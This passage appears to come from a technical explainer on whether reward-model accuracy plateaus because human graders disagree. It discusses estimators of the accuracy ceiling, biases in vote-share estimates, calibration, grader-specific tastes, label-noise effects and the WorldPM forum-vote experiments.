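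Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, demonstrated this with simulated graders. Two graders sorted cases into two classes at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each case. Each grader labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled 100 test cases. A simple statistical model trained on the combined labels predicted the test labels. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was about 0.35 between the model and the graders, and 0.16 between the two graders. Since the two classes were equally common, these values correspond to agreement on about 67.5% and 58% of cases. By the formula above, the ceiling was at most 70%, so the model exceeded the graders' agreement with each other by nearly ten points while staying within the limit.

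In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the graders different thresholds, made them more consistent, or hid from the model a second number that the graders used. The model still beat inter-grader agreement under a broad range of conditions, but it fell short when the hidden number mattered enough to the graders. A reward model that only matches agreement might therefore be missing something its graders respond to. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, described in six papers, that outperformed agreement.

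Researchers who mistake agreement between graders for the ceiling on accuracy may replace a dataset too early. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected new word-similarity judgments in 2015, partly because models had reached human agreement on the existing sets, although models may still have had room to improve on them. As recently as 2026, *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* called agreement between graders a human ceiling. Its four graders agreed with one another 57.6% of the time on average across 168 images, but a model acting as a judge matched the majority's grade 67.9% of the time. Part of that difference arises because a majority is easier to predict than one person.

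In the conversation data behind the Anthropic learning curve, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on roughly 320 held-out comparisons. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The formula can't turn this 63% into an upper limit on accuracy, because it needs two graders from the same pool. It would give 75.5%, close to the roughly 72% that their reward models reached on helpfulness, but researchers and crowdworkers may have had different standards. If so, crowdworkers could have agreed with one another much more often, and a model trained on their verdicts could go well above 75.5%. The 63% gives only a lower limit on how predictable the crowdworkers were on those comparisons, so it doesn't show how close the learning curve came to its upper limit.

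### Estimating the ceiling from vote shares

With many verdicts on each comparison, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly, rather than as a range. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error by averaging min(p, 1 − p), the share of graders on the losing side, where p is the share who prefer the first response. The method needs only p for each comparison, and uses neither a trained model nor the items themselves. If the values of p are exact, 10,000 comparisons put the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time.

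Nobody knows p exactly, and the natural substitute is the share of a few votes. Ishida and colleagues prove that this generally biases the estimated Bayes error, because random variation in the votes affects which side counts as the minority. Suppose graders are evenly split on a comparison and three of them vote. All three agree a quarter of the time, which gives an estimated error of 0. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 1/3. The estimate averages 0.25, while the true Bayes error is 0.5, so a test set made up entirely of such comparisons would appear to have an accuracy ceiling of 75% instead of 50%.

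The table shows the average estimated ceiling for two kinds of comparison.

| Votes per comparison | Graders evenly split (true ceiling 50%) | Graders split 80 to 20 (true ceiling 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 81.4% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 80.1% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 80.0% |

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that using vote shares always biases the estimated Bayes error downward, which makes the accuracy ceiling look too high. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of votes when one side has a clear lead, but only to the square root of that number near an even split. The method therefore works worst on close comparisons, which are the ones that keep the ceiling low.

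With three votes, the average share on the winning side is exactly (1 + A)/2, where A is the agreement rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard comparisons. For agreement of 72% this is 86%, which is above the highest possible ceiling of 83%. A third vote adds no information about the mix, but a fourth does. In the summarisation project, the researcher's verdict served as the fourth vote.

This bias affects the ceiling proposed in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. The proposed ceiling for a model that imitates the panel is 74.1%, the average share of designers on the winning side. Five people choosing by coin toss would average 68.8% on this measure. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%, so two designers agreed about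 58% of the time. By the formula, no model could predict a single designer's choice more than 69.5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues, however, score models against the verdict of the whole panel, which has a different ceiling. If all the pairs were equally difficult, a perfect predictor would match the majority of five graders 83% of the time. The panel would then split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on 16%, 39% and 45% of pairs, close to the observed rates, whereas a mix of unanimous pairs and coin flips would give 21%, 27% and 53%. Zhu and colleagues advise treating any accuracy above 78% as a sign of leaked test data or a similar mistake, but a sound model might exceed that. Their trained model reached 61.1%, which probably leaves more room for improvement than the 74.1% figure suggests.

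The type of label matters just as much for the summaries. If all those comparisons were equally difficult, the highest possible accuracy would be 83% for predicting one contractor's verdict and over 92% for predicting the majority verdict of three. A reward model that went from 75% on single verdicts to 80% on majority verdicts might therefore not have improved.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tested how much the choice of estimator matters when only about three people have labelled each short text for emotion. With seven emotion categories, standard estimators put the lowest possible error anywhere from 25.8% to 39.1%. Depending on the estimator and settings, the estimated unavoidable share of one classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, and a share above 100% would mean the classifier had done better than is possible.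 The only conclusion that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. With so few votes, a claim that a reward model has reached its ceiling may depend more on the estimator than on the model.

More votes don't help if the voters worked under different conditions from the original labelers. Ushio and colleagues give an example from image classification, where about 50 people had judged each of 10,000 images. The estimated Bayes error was higher than the error of an existing classifier, which should be impossible. They suggest that the original labels came from full-size images, while the voters saw shrunken versions and were less sure. Likewise, votes from hurried graders would give too low an accuracy ceiling for labels from careful ones.

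### A noise correction in practice

Some researchers use agreement between graders to correct a model's accuracy for noise in the labels. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a formula for scoring travel itineraries and fitted its 13 weights to verdicts from 203 travel experts. Three experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time on average, and the formula matched the experts' choice 60.3% of the time.

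To interpret the 60.3%, Qu and colleagues assume that each pair has one true answer out of K = 3 options, that every expert gives it with the same probability r, and that errors fall evenly on the other options. Agreement is then

A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1),

and 71.7% agreement gives r ≈ 83.9%, which they call the human reliability ceiling. If the scoring formula finds the true answer with probability s, it matches an expert with probability sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)/(K − 1). Setting this equal to 60.3% gives s ≈ 68.9%. They conclude that the scoring formula achieves 68.9/83.9, or about 82%, of the human ceiling.

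With only two options, the expression for r reduces to (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, the upper end of the range. Using one r for every pair again assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Qu and colleagues check their model by predicting how often all three experts agree, and both the predicted and observed rates are about 59%. However, a mix of pairs on which graders always agree, pairs on which they choose at random between two options, and some on which they choose at random among three can produce the same pairwise and three-way agreement rates with a ceiling of only 71.7%. With two options, the check would not test the model at all, because pairwise agreement alone determines how often three graders are unanimous.

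The correction also treats the 60.3% as agreement with single experts, but Qu and colleagues measured agreement with the majority vote of three experts. Under their own assumptions, such majorities are right about 96% of the time, which leaves much less noise to correct for. The adjusted figure would be about 62% instead of 68.9%. Raw accuracy, the agreement rate and the type of label are therefore more informative than a single percentage of the human ceiling.

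### Why good calibration does not settle the matter

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the graders' choices on average. For example, graders prefer 70% of the responses to which it gives a 70% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those also trained on red-teaming comparisons were slightly underconfident. Good calibration doesn't show that a model has learned the graders' true vote shares, or that its remaining uncertainty comes from the graders.

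Suppose graders prefer the longer response in 70% of comparisons, and a reward model has learned only this. It always gives the longer response a 70% chance of being preferred, so it is perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate. But the graders might be unanimous on every comparison, preferring the longer response when the extra text is relevant and the shorter one when it isn't. A model that could recognise relevance would then be 100% accurate. Ushio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model always answers 50% and is perfectly calibrated although the Bayes error is zero.

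Using a calibrated model's probabilities to estimate the ceiling is circular. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the comparisons where it is 70% confident, and likewise at every other confidence level, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Given these probabilities, the estimator of Ishida and colleagues would return the model's error rate as the Bayes error, and every calibrated model would appear to have reached its ceiling.

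Ushio and colleagues show that one calibration method can recover the Bayes error from distorted probabilities. Isotonic calibration sorts the items by their estimated probabilities, then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits one actual label per item. As the number of items grows, the estimate converges on the true Bayes error, provided that the original probabilities ranked the items correctly by true vote share. The model that uses only length fails this condition, because it can't distinguish comparisons where everyone prefers the longer response from those where everyone prefers the shorter one. Nobody knows whether a reward model on a plateau ranks items correctly, so the evidence has to come from repeated verdicts by the graders themselves.

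## Whether disagreement between graders is random

The accuracy ceiling depends on what information the predictor receives, and a reward model's input usually doesn't include who is judging. Suppose two graders, Ann and Ben, each judge a random half of a large set of comparisons. Ann always prefers the shorter response, Ben always prefers the longer one, and both would give the same verdicts if asked again. The shorter response then wins half the time, so a reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses can't exceed 50% accuracy, no matter how much data it is trained on. A model that also receives the grader's name could reach 100% after a few comparisons from each grader.

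Label noise is variation in labels that the predictor's input doesn't explain. The variation between Ann and Ben is therefore all noise for the first model but not noise at all for the second, although the labels are the same. So a reward model can level off at its ceiling, as premise 2 requires, and still predict every individual grader badly.

### Slips, tastes, unclear tasks and missing information

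Graders can disagree for at least four reasons. One of them may make a mistake, such as misreading a response, and would often judge differently on a second try. They may have stable differences in taste, like Ann and Ben. The task may be underspecified. For example, if the prompt doesn't say whether to be brief or thorough, one grader may reward a brief answer and another a thorough one. Or a grader may have information that the model lacks, such as an earlier part of the conversation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds that the rating form may make a grader choose one option even when they find both reasonable.

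Asking the same people again helps to separate slips from stable differences. For one comparison, let z be the probability that a particular grader picks response A on any given occasion, and let p be the average of z across the pool. The grader repeats a verdict with probability z² + (1 − z)². Averaged over all graders, this comes to p² + (1 − p)² + 2 Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of z between graders. The first two terms are the inter-grader agreement, so

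repeat consistency − inter-grader agreement = 2 Var(z).

If the graders differ only through slips, repeat consistency equals the rate at which two verdicts from graders drawn at random match. For Ann and Ben, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%, which gives the largest possible variance, 0.25. To measure the gap, both rates must come from the same comparisons, and the graders must not remember their first answers.

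The ten people who repeated their judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent when their original preference was slight. The study therefore tested its models only on strong preferences.

Graders' slips don't necessarily cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a grader's state while labelling shifts verdicts systematically. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer value-laden questions without a settled preference. When they removed highly inconsistent graders, the majority's harm classification changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is biased in a particular direction. The shift in the mean is weak evidence for this by itself, because people who answer at random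 also pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistent graders may not understand the task in the same way. A grader who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could give the same answer every time a question is repeated.

Researchers have tried to measure these components in a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged whether all four people's labels and explanations, including their own, made sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between graders, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale.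 When it meant a label that the grader who gave it later rejected, error rates varied more between graders (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four people are too few to measure variation between graders precisely, but the apparent source of disagreement depended heavily on what counted as an error.

### What graders disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 comparisons with four graders each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 with three to five). The paper counts a comparison as diverging if graders preferred different responses, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

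They sorted the causes into ten categories within four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. The table shows the main causes as shares of the diverging comparisons. A comparison can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
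| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from graders' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites their work as evidence that graders' errors explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements. But the error category in the table covers faults in the responses, such as false statements, which graders may miss or weigh differently, so it doesn't measure how often graders make mistakes.

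The categories also rest on the researchers' reading of the responses. They developed the taxonomy on 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and checked their agreement with one another on 50 more from each. If two responses differ mainly in length, graders may split because they have firm, opposite tastes, or because they don't much care and choose on a whim. The strength of graders' preferences is stronger evidence against whims. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, some graders significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Graders who didn't much care wouldn't usually report strong preferences in both directions.

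Standard reward models didn't detect these splits. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a model's two scores was smaller on strongly contested comparisons than on others. Given one comparison of each kind, choosing the one with the smaller gap picked out the contested one 40% to 49% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They then trained a model to predict both an average score and how much graders' opinions varied. It identified the contested comparison 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy, though, almost matched that of a standard model trained on majority verdicts, at 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. A learning curve of accuracy would therefore not distinguish a model that can partly predict where graders disagree from one that can't.

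Some disagreement arises because the responses are nearly the same. In an example from the OpenAI summarisation data, given in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), graders split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared such cases with prompts that have several good answers. Three people estimated how a group of ten would vote on each of 150 comparisons. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The correlation was almost the same whether or not the responses were distinguishable (0.64 against 0.63). The sample was small, and the estimates were guesses about other people's votes.

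Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected actual votes from many more people. They made ten pairs of responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people judged each pair, and they often disagreed about which response was better. Separately, 25 people rated each of 15 responses per prompt on a five-point scale. The team compared the human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges. The correlations were substantially lower where people disagreed most, and where they considered the responses similar in quality.

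Part of that fall would occur even if the models' errors were no larger on contested comparisons, because errors of the same size reduce the correlation more when average human ratings are close together. The human averages are also imprecise. If a population is evenly split, the share of 25 votes that favors one response has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so some apparent differences between contested pairs are due to chance. The study shows that a single score represents people's opinions poorly on such prompts, but it can't show whether those opinions are stable, because each person voted only once.

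### Telling the model who is judging

If graders have stable tastes, a model should predict their choices better when it is given their identities. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooled training produces a model of the average grader, who may not resemble any actual person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Always choosing the first response disappoints 49% of them, while choosing according to each person's preference can satisfy everyone.

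Learning such preferences takes data from many people as well as many comparisons. Barreto and colleagues consider m graders who each judge n comparisons. They prove that, for any fixed predictor, the average loss on these data differs from the loss on the whole population by at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is how much the loss varies from one comparison to another for the same grader, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between graders. More comparisons per grader reduce only the W term. Reducing the effect of B takes more graders.

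For example, let W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 100 graders judging 100 comparisons each, the bound is 0.043. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.042, whereas 10,000 people judging one comparison each would lower it to 0.006. These are limits on the possible error, not predictions of accuracy. They suggest that a curve could also flatten because a team keeps collecting comparisons from the same few people but tests the model on new people. Barreto and colleagues extend the result to predictors chosen by training, with a larger bound for more flexible models. If everyone has the same tastes, modelling individuals brings no benefit and may require more data.

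The proposed model learns a set of features shared by all graders, φ(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. Each grader h has a list of weights w_h, and the score is the weighted sum of the features. One feature might measure length, with a positive weight for Ben and a negative one for Ann. For a new grader, the features stay fixed and the model learns only the weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated graders who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, including its length and number of adverbs. The model had to discover useful features from the graders' verdicts. After ten comparisons from each new grader, it predicted about 70% of their other verdicts correctly, well above a pooled baseline that ignored who the grader was. In a second experiment, existing reward models served as the graders, and the method matched or beat the pooled baseline in most cases.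 These experiments show that a model can learn individual tastes when they exist in a suitable form, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement between real people is explained by such tastes.

Personalisation has produced smaller gains with real people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used conversations from 1,287 people in the PRISM dataset and summary comparisons from 40 people. A pooled model predicted 64.4% of the PRISM verdicts and 67.8% of the summary verdicts. A personalised model built on what appears to be the same starting model reached 64.9% and 68.8%. Switching to a newer starting model raised these figures to 65.3% and 69.6%, so only part of the total improvement came from personalisation. The PRISM participants averaged six conversations each, half of them reserved for testing, and the model learned each summary grader's tastes from at most 100 comparisons. The small gains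 may mean that these people have similar tastes or that the method had too little data to find their differences.

In the same study, accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users was about 38%, below chance. Small test sets would produce a similar result even if these users' tastes were not unusual. If a model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest measured accuracy would average about 37%.

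### Noise in test labels and in training labels

Truly random errors have different effects on testing and training. Suppose every comparison has one true verdict, and each test label is flipped with probability ρ, regardless of the responses. If a model predicts the true verdict with probability a, it matches the label either when it is right and the label is unflipped, or when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

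a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + a(1 − 2ρ).

If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random (ρ = 0.2), a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time, and a perfect model scores 80%. Random flips in the test set multiply the gap between the model's accuracy and 50% by 1 − 2ρ. This makes the learning curve lower and flatter but doesn't change how much training data the model needs to reach its plateau.

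Flips in the training labels don't change which verdict is better supported as long as ρ is below one half, but they make that verdict harder to detect. If a verdict for A counts as +1 and a verdict for B as −1, and clean labels on some kind of comparison average d, flips reduce that average to d(1 − 2ρ). When d is small, the random error in the average of N labels is about 1/√N with or without flips, so detecting the verdict equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels.

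The table shows both effects. The test columns assume clean training labels, and the last column assumes clean test labels.

| Flip rate ρ | Measured accuracy if true accuracy is 90% | How a true gain of 5 points appears | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 4 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 3 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 2 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 1 point | 25 times |

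Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in their four datasets and trained reward models on the result. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. Guessing already achieves 50% accuracy, so these percentages overstate how much the models still learned. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, for example, keeping 78.9% to 95.4% of it would mean an accuracy of 55.2% to 66.8%.

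The better results roughly fit the formula. Needing 6.3 times as much data is equivalent to losing about 2.6 doublings, which would lower accuracy by 2.6 points at the older rate of about one point per doubling. That is close to the 3.2-point fall from 70% to 66.8%. The worst result, for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, is a far larger drop. The formula assumes that a model averages out the flips, and a model that memorises them can do much worse. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, since the chat version of the same model kept 92.7% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF, although it had already trained on part of the dataset.

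As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. They should move this way, because if 30% of labels are random flips, even an obvious verdict should get a probability of only 70%. This shift also explains how accuracy can stay high while the score gaps shrink.

Unlike many human errors, these flips were unrelated to the content of the responses. More data won't average out a bias that the graders share, such as favouring confident but false answers. The experiment is therefore evidence of robustness to random errors, but not to human error in general.

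The test formula also fails if flips are concentrated on particular comparisons. Suppose the labels are coin tosses on 40% of comparisons and have no noise on the other 60%. The average flip rate is 20%, which would reduce a measured gain by two fifths if the flips were spread evenly. In this dataset, though, a gain on the noise-free comparisons appears in full.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

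*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) estimates that 38.97% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, a dataset of paired Reddit replies. Its estimates for three other datasets range from 1.44% to 6.09%. Each estimate is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, software that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predicted probabilities.

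The first estimate, 39%, can't be the rate of random flips in the helpfulness comparisons of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. If it were, no model could score above 61% on them, but Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0%.

A likely reason for the high estimates is that Pan and colleagues' method scores one response at a time. Their total of 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF is twice the number of comparisons in its public training set, which suggests that they labelled each preferred response as good and each rejected one as bad. But a rejected response can be good if the alternative is better. Suppose both responses are drawn at random from the same pool, and a grader always picks the better one. A response that is better than a share u of the pool wins with probability u. Someone who sees only that response can correctly predict whether it won with probability at most max(u, 1 − u), which averages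 75% across the pool. Even the best predictions would therefore be wrong for a quarter of the labels, although the grader is perfectly consistent.

The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. The three datasets with low estimates have scores for individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. Low estimates don't prove that labels are correct, because an AI grader with a simple, consistent bias could produce labels that a model can easily predict.

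Even with both responses available, a flag would show only that the label and the model disagree. The grader may have made a mistake, the model may have failed on a hard comparison, or the grader may consistently prefer responses that most graders don't. There would also be many flags if a grader's verdicts were consistent but too hard for existing models to learn. A model that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of any balanced set of labels, however reliable they were.

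Pan and colleagues tested their method for excluding noisy labels by randomly flipping labels in the three datasets with low estimates, leaving the test labels unchanged. The method predicted the original labels better than existing alternatives. This shows that it can reduce the harm from random flips, but not that it can distinguish a grader's mistake from a hard case.

Removing comparisons that graders disagree on can make a reward model worse. Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 summary comparisons. One set had the highest agreement between graders, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels similar to the original data, and one was a random sample. When tested on 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on low agreement did clearly worst. The model trained on a range of agreement levels did best, ahead of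 the one trained on the highest agreement.

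## Plateaus that come from the learner or from the test set

A reward model can stop improving well below the accuracy ceiling even if its graders are perfectly consistent and follow learnable rules. The model may be too small for the task, or it may be on a temporary plateau partway through training. The test labels may also come from graders whose preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the training data.

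### Forum votes and three kinds of test

*WorldPM*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, is the best-documented case. The researchers paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes, with the asker's acceptance counting as an extra upvote. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, using each pair only once. During training, they measured log loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

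Three of the test sets are adversarial. They pair a sound response with one that looks good but is off topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Loss on these fell as a power law at every model size.

Six of the tests are objective. They cover programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction-following, and their labels come from checking against a known answer or requirement. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently on these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two of them and got worse on harder ones, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't generalise to any of the six.

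The other three test sets are subjective. One uses votes from Chatbot Arena, another uses verdicts by HelpSteer2's trained graders, and the third uses verdicts by GPT-4 with some human checking. Loss on these soon levelled off or began to rise at every model size, and performance stopped improving after about 3 million pairs. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

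The result may not mean that machines can learn facts and error-spotting from ever more data but human taste only up to a low limit. Liu and colleagues cite it as showing that learning subjective preferences doesn't scale, and see a partial parallel in their own flat curve for unchecked comparisons.

### Why the flat curves do not measure a human ceiling

The models were trained to predict forum votes, but the subjective tests used other graders. On held-out forum votes, accuracy kept rising with more data and larger models, so the models were still learning to predict the graders they were trained on. In one of the three tests, GPT-4 supplied most of the verdicts, so a plateau there wouldn't show a limit on predicting people.

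Higher scores by other models show that the Arena votes were more predictable than the forum-trained models' scores suggested. Rising accuracy on forum votes alone would not rule out a low ceiling for Arena votes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs predicted 62.8% of the Arena votes, and 2 million pairs raised this only to 63.1%. The *WorldPM* team trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 comparisons from RLHFlow, a different public collection, and it scored 65.5%. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on that collection scored 67.6%. The training settings differed too, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

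On the same test, the Llama-based Skywork model of Liu and colleagues scored 77.3%, and an experimental version that also trained on discarded comparisons with their labels reversed scored 79.8%. The two papers' figures are comparable, since an older reward model, ArmoRM, scored 60.2% in one and 60.6% in the other. Leaked test data probably doesn't explain these scores, because Liu and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test prompt, and a stricter search afterwards found no real overlap.

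The same test also shows that a plateau across a whole field can be misleading. Liu and colleagues list 24 earlier reward models with about 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, and none predicted more than 64.2% of the Arena votes. These results were weaker evidence of a limit at around 65% than 24 independent attempts would have been, because many of the models had similar origins. Of the 20 open models with the highest scores on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

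*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. Seven reward models scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but all scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on a new test of subjective everyday requests. The paper describes 70% as an accuracy ceiling and links it to human agreement of 70% to 80%. But 70% agreement allows a ceiling as high as 82%, and 80% agreement allows one as high as 89%. The paper also suggests that preferences on such tasks split roughly 70 to 30, but if every comparison split that way, two people would agree only 58% of the time. One of the seven models was the same Skywork model that predicted 77.3% of the Arena votes. Its lower score on the new test may reflect harder comparisons, different graders or real inconsistency, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

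Noisy forum votes are not a good explanation for the flat curves either. If they were the problem, a model trained on narrow wins should do worse than one trained on clear wins. *WorldPM* found almost no difference on Arena votes. The model trained on pairs separated by one or two net votes scored 63.1%, and the one trained on pairs separated by at least eleven scored 62.5%. The topic also made little difference, since training only on the mathematics site gave 62.9%, against 62.8% for StackExchange as a whole.

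A mismatch between graders can flatten a curve completely. Suppose that, after some point, a model improves only on comparisons where forum voters would prefer the shorter response, and its accuracy at predicting their choices on these comparisons rises from 57% to 67%. Suppose also that Arena voters would disagree with the forum voters on half of these comparisons. If the improvement is spread evenly, the model's accuracy on Arena votes rises ten points where the two groups agree and falls ten points where they disagree, so its overall accuracy on Arena votes doesn't change. If the groups disagree on more than half, that accuracy falls as the model gets better at predicting forum votes.

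In one real example, an Arena user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. This is false, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user voted for a response that claimed to prove the statement over one that gave this counterexample. The forum-trained model scored them −1.84 and 0.76, which gives the user's choice a probability of about 7% and a loss of 2.67, against 0.69 for an undecided model. The model scored the correct response higher, but the test penalizes this because it measures only how well the model predicts votes. The team chose this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

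### Length and formatting

One likely source of conflict is style. To measure its effect, the team compared the two responses in each test comparison on four features: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They divided each difference by the total for both responses, so a response of 300 tokens against one of 100 would get (300 − 100)/400 = 0.5 for length, before a final rescaling. They then predicted the grader's choice with sigmoid(R), where

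R = αD + β·Z.

D is the difference between the reward model's two scores, and Z is the list of style differences. The team fitted the weights α and β to the test labels, which lets the formula adapt to each group's taste in length and formatting. For comparison, they also fitted α with β set to zero.

Controlling for style barely changed the loss on HelpSteer2 but changed it substantially on the Arena votes and GPT-4's verdicts, and the change grew with training and model size. Style had hidden some of the benefit of size, because with style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's verdicts, where it was still slightly behind.

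Style doesn't fully explain the plateau, because more training data brought no improvement on the subjective tests even when style was controlled. *WorldPM* leaves the rest as an open question but suggests that forum voters and the test graders may also differ in ways the four style features miss. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation either, because a smaller α would correct scores that had become too far apart.

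During the flat stretch, the models were becoming less biased towards longer answers. Forum voters tend to favour longer answers, but the models' predictions on held-out votes followed length more closely than the votes did. This excess shrank with more data and larger models. When the longer answer had won the vote, accuracy was already 82% very early in training and stayed about there. When the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

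This difference is hard to see in overall accuracy. If the longer answer won 60% of the time, overall accuracy would start at 72%, and a ten-point gain on the comparisons won by the shorter answer would raise it by only four points. The summarisation reward model had a similar weakness on edits that made a summary shorter. The forum results suggest that more data can reduce this kind of error, but only slowly.

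The point where a curve levels off can also depend on the judge's instructions. In another experiment, the team generated 256 responses to each prompt, had the reward model choose the best, and sent the choices to two AI judges. As training continued, the reward model chose shorter responses. Arena Hard's judge is told to value concise answers and to write its own answer first, and its scores for the 72-billion-parameter reward model rose until the model had trained on about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge simply picks the best output from a human perspective, and its scores for the same model peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

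### A sudden fall in the loss

The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. At the same moment, the gradients, which determine how much each training step changes the model, rose sharply and then settled. *WorldPM* calls this a "moment of epiphany" and infers that the model had found a more general way of representing preferences.

That is possible, but the evidence is one event in one training run. A batch of unusual data or optimiser instability could also cause a gradient spike, and a second run with the pairs in a different order would help rule these out. The run also ended at about 15 million pairs, only a quarter of a doubling after the spike, which is too soon to measure a new slope. The subjective tests give no sign that a better representation of forum preferences made other graders easier to predict.

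The loss had been falling slowly before the drop, so it had not strictly plateaued. But a smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop, which is a reason for caution about extrapolation.

### Models that are too small

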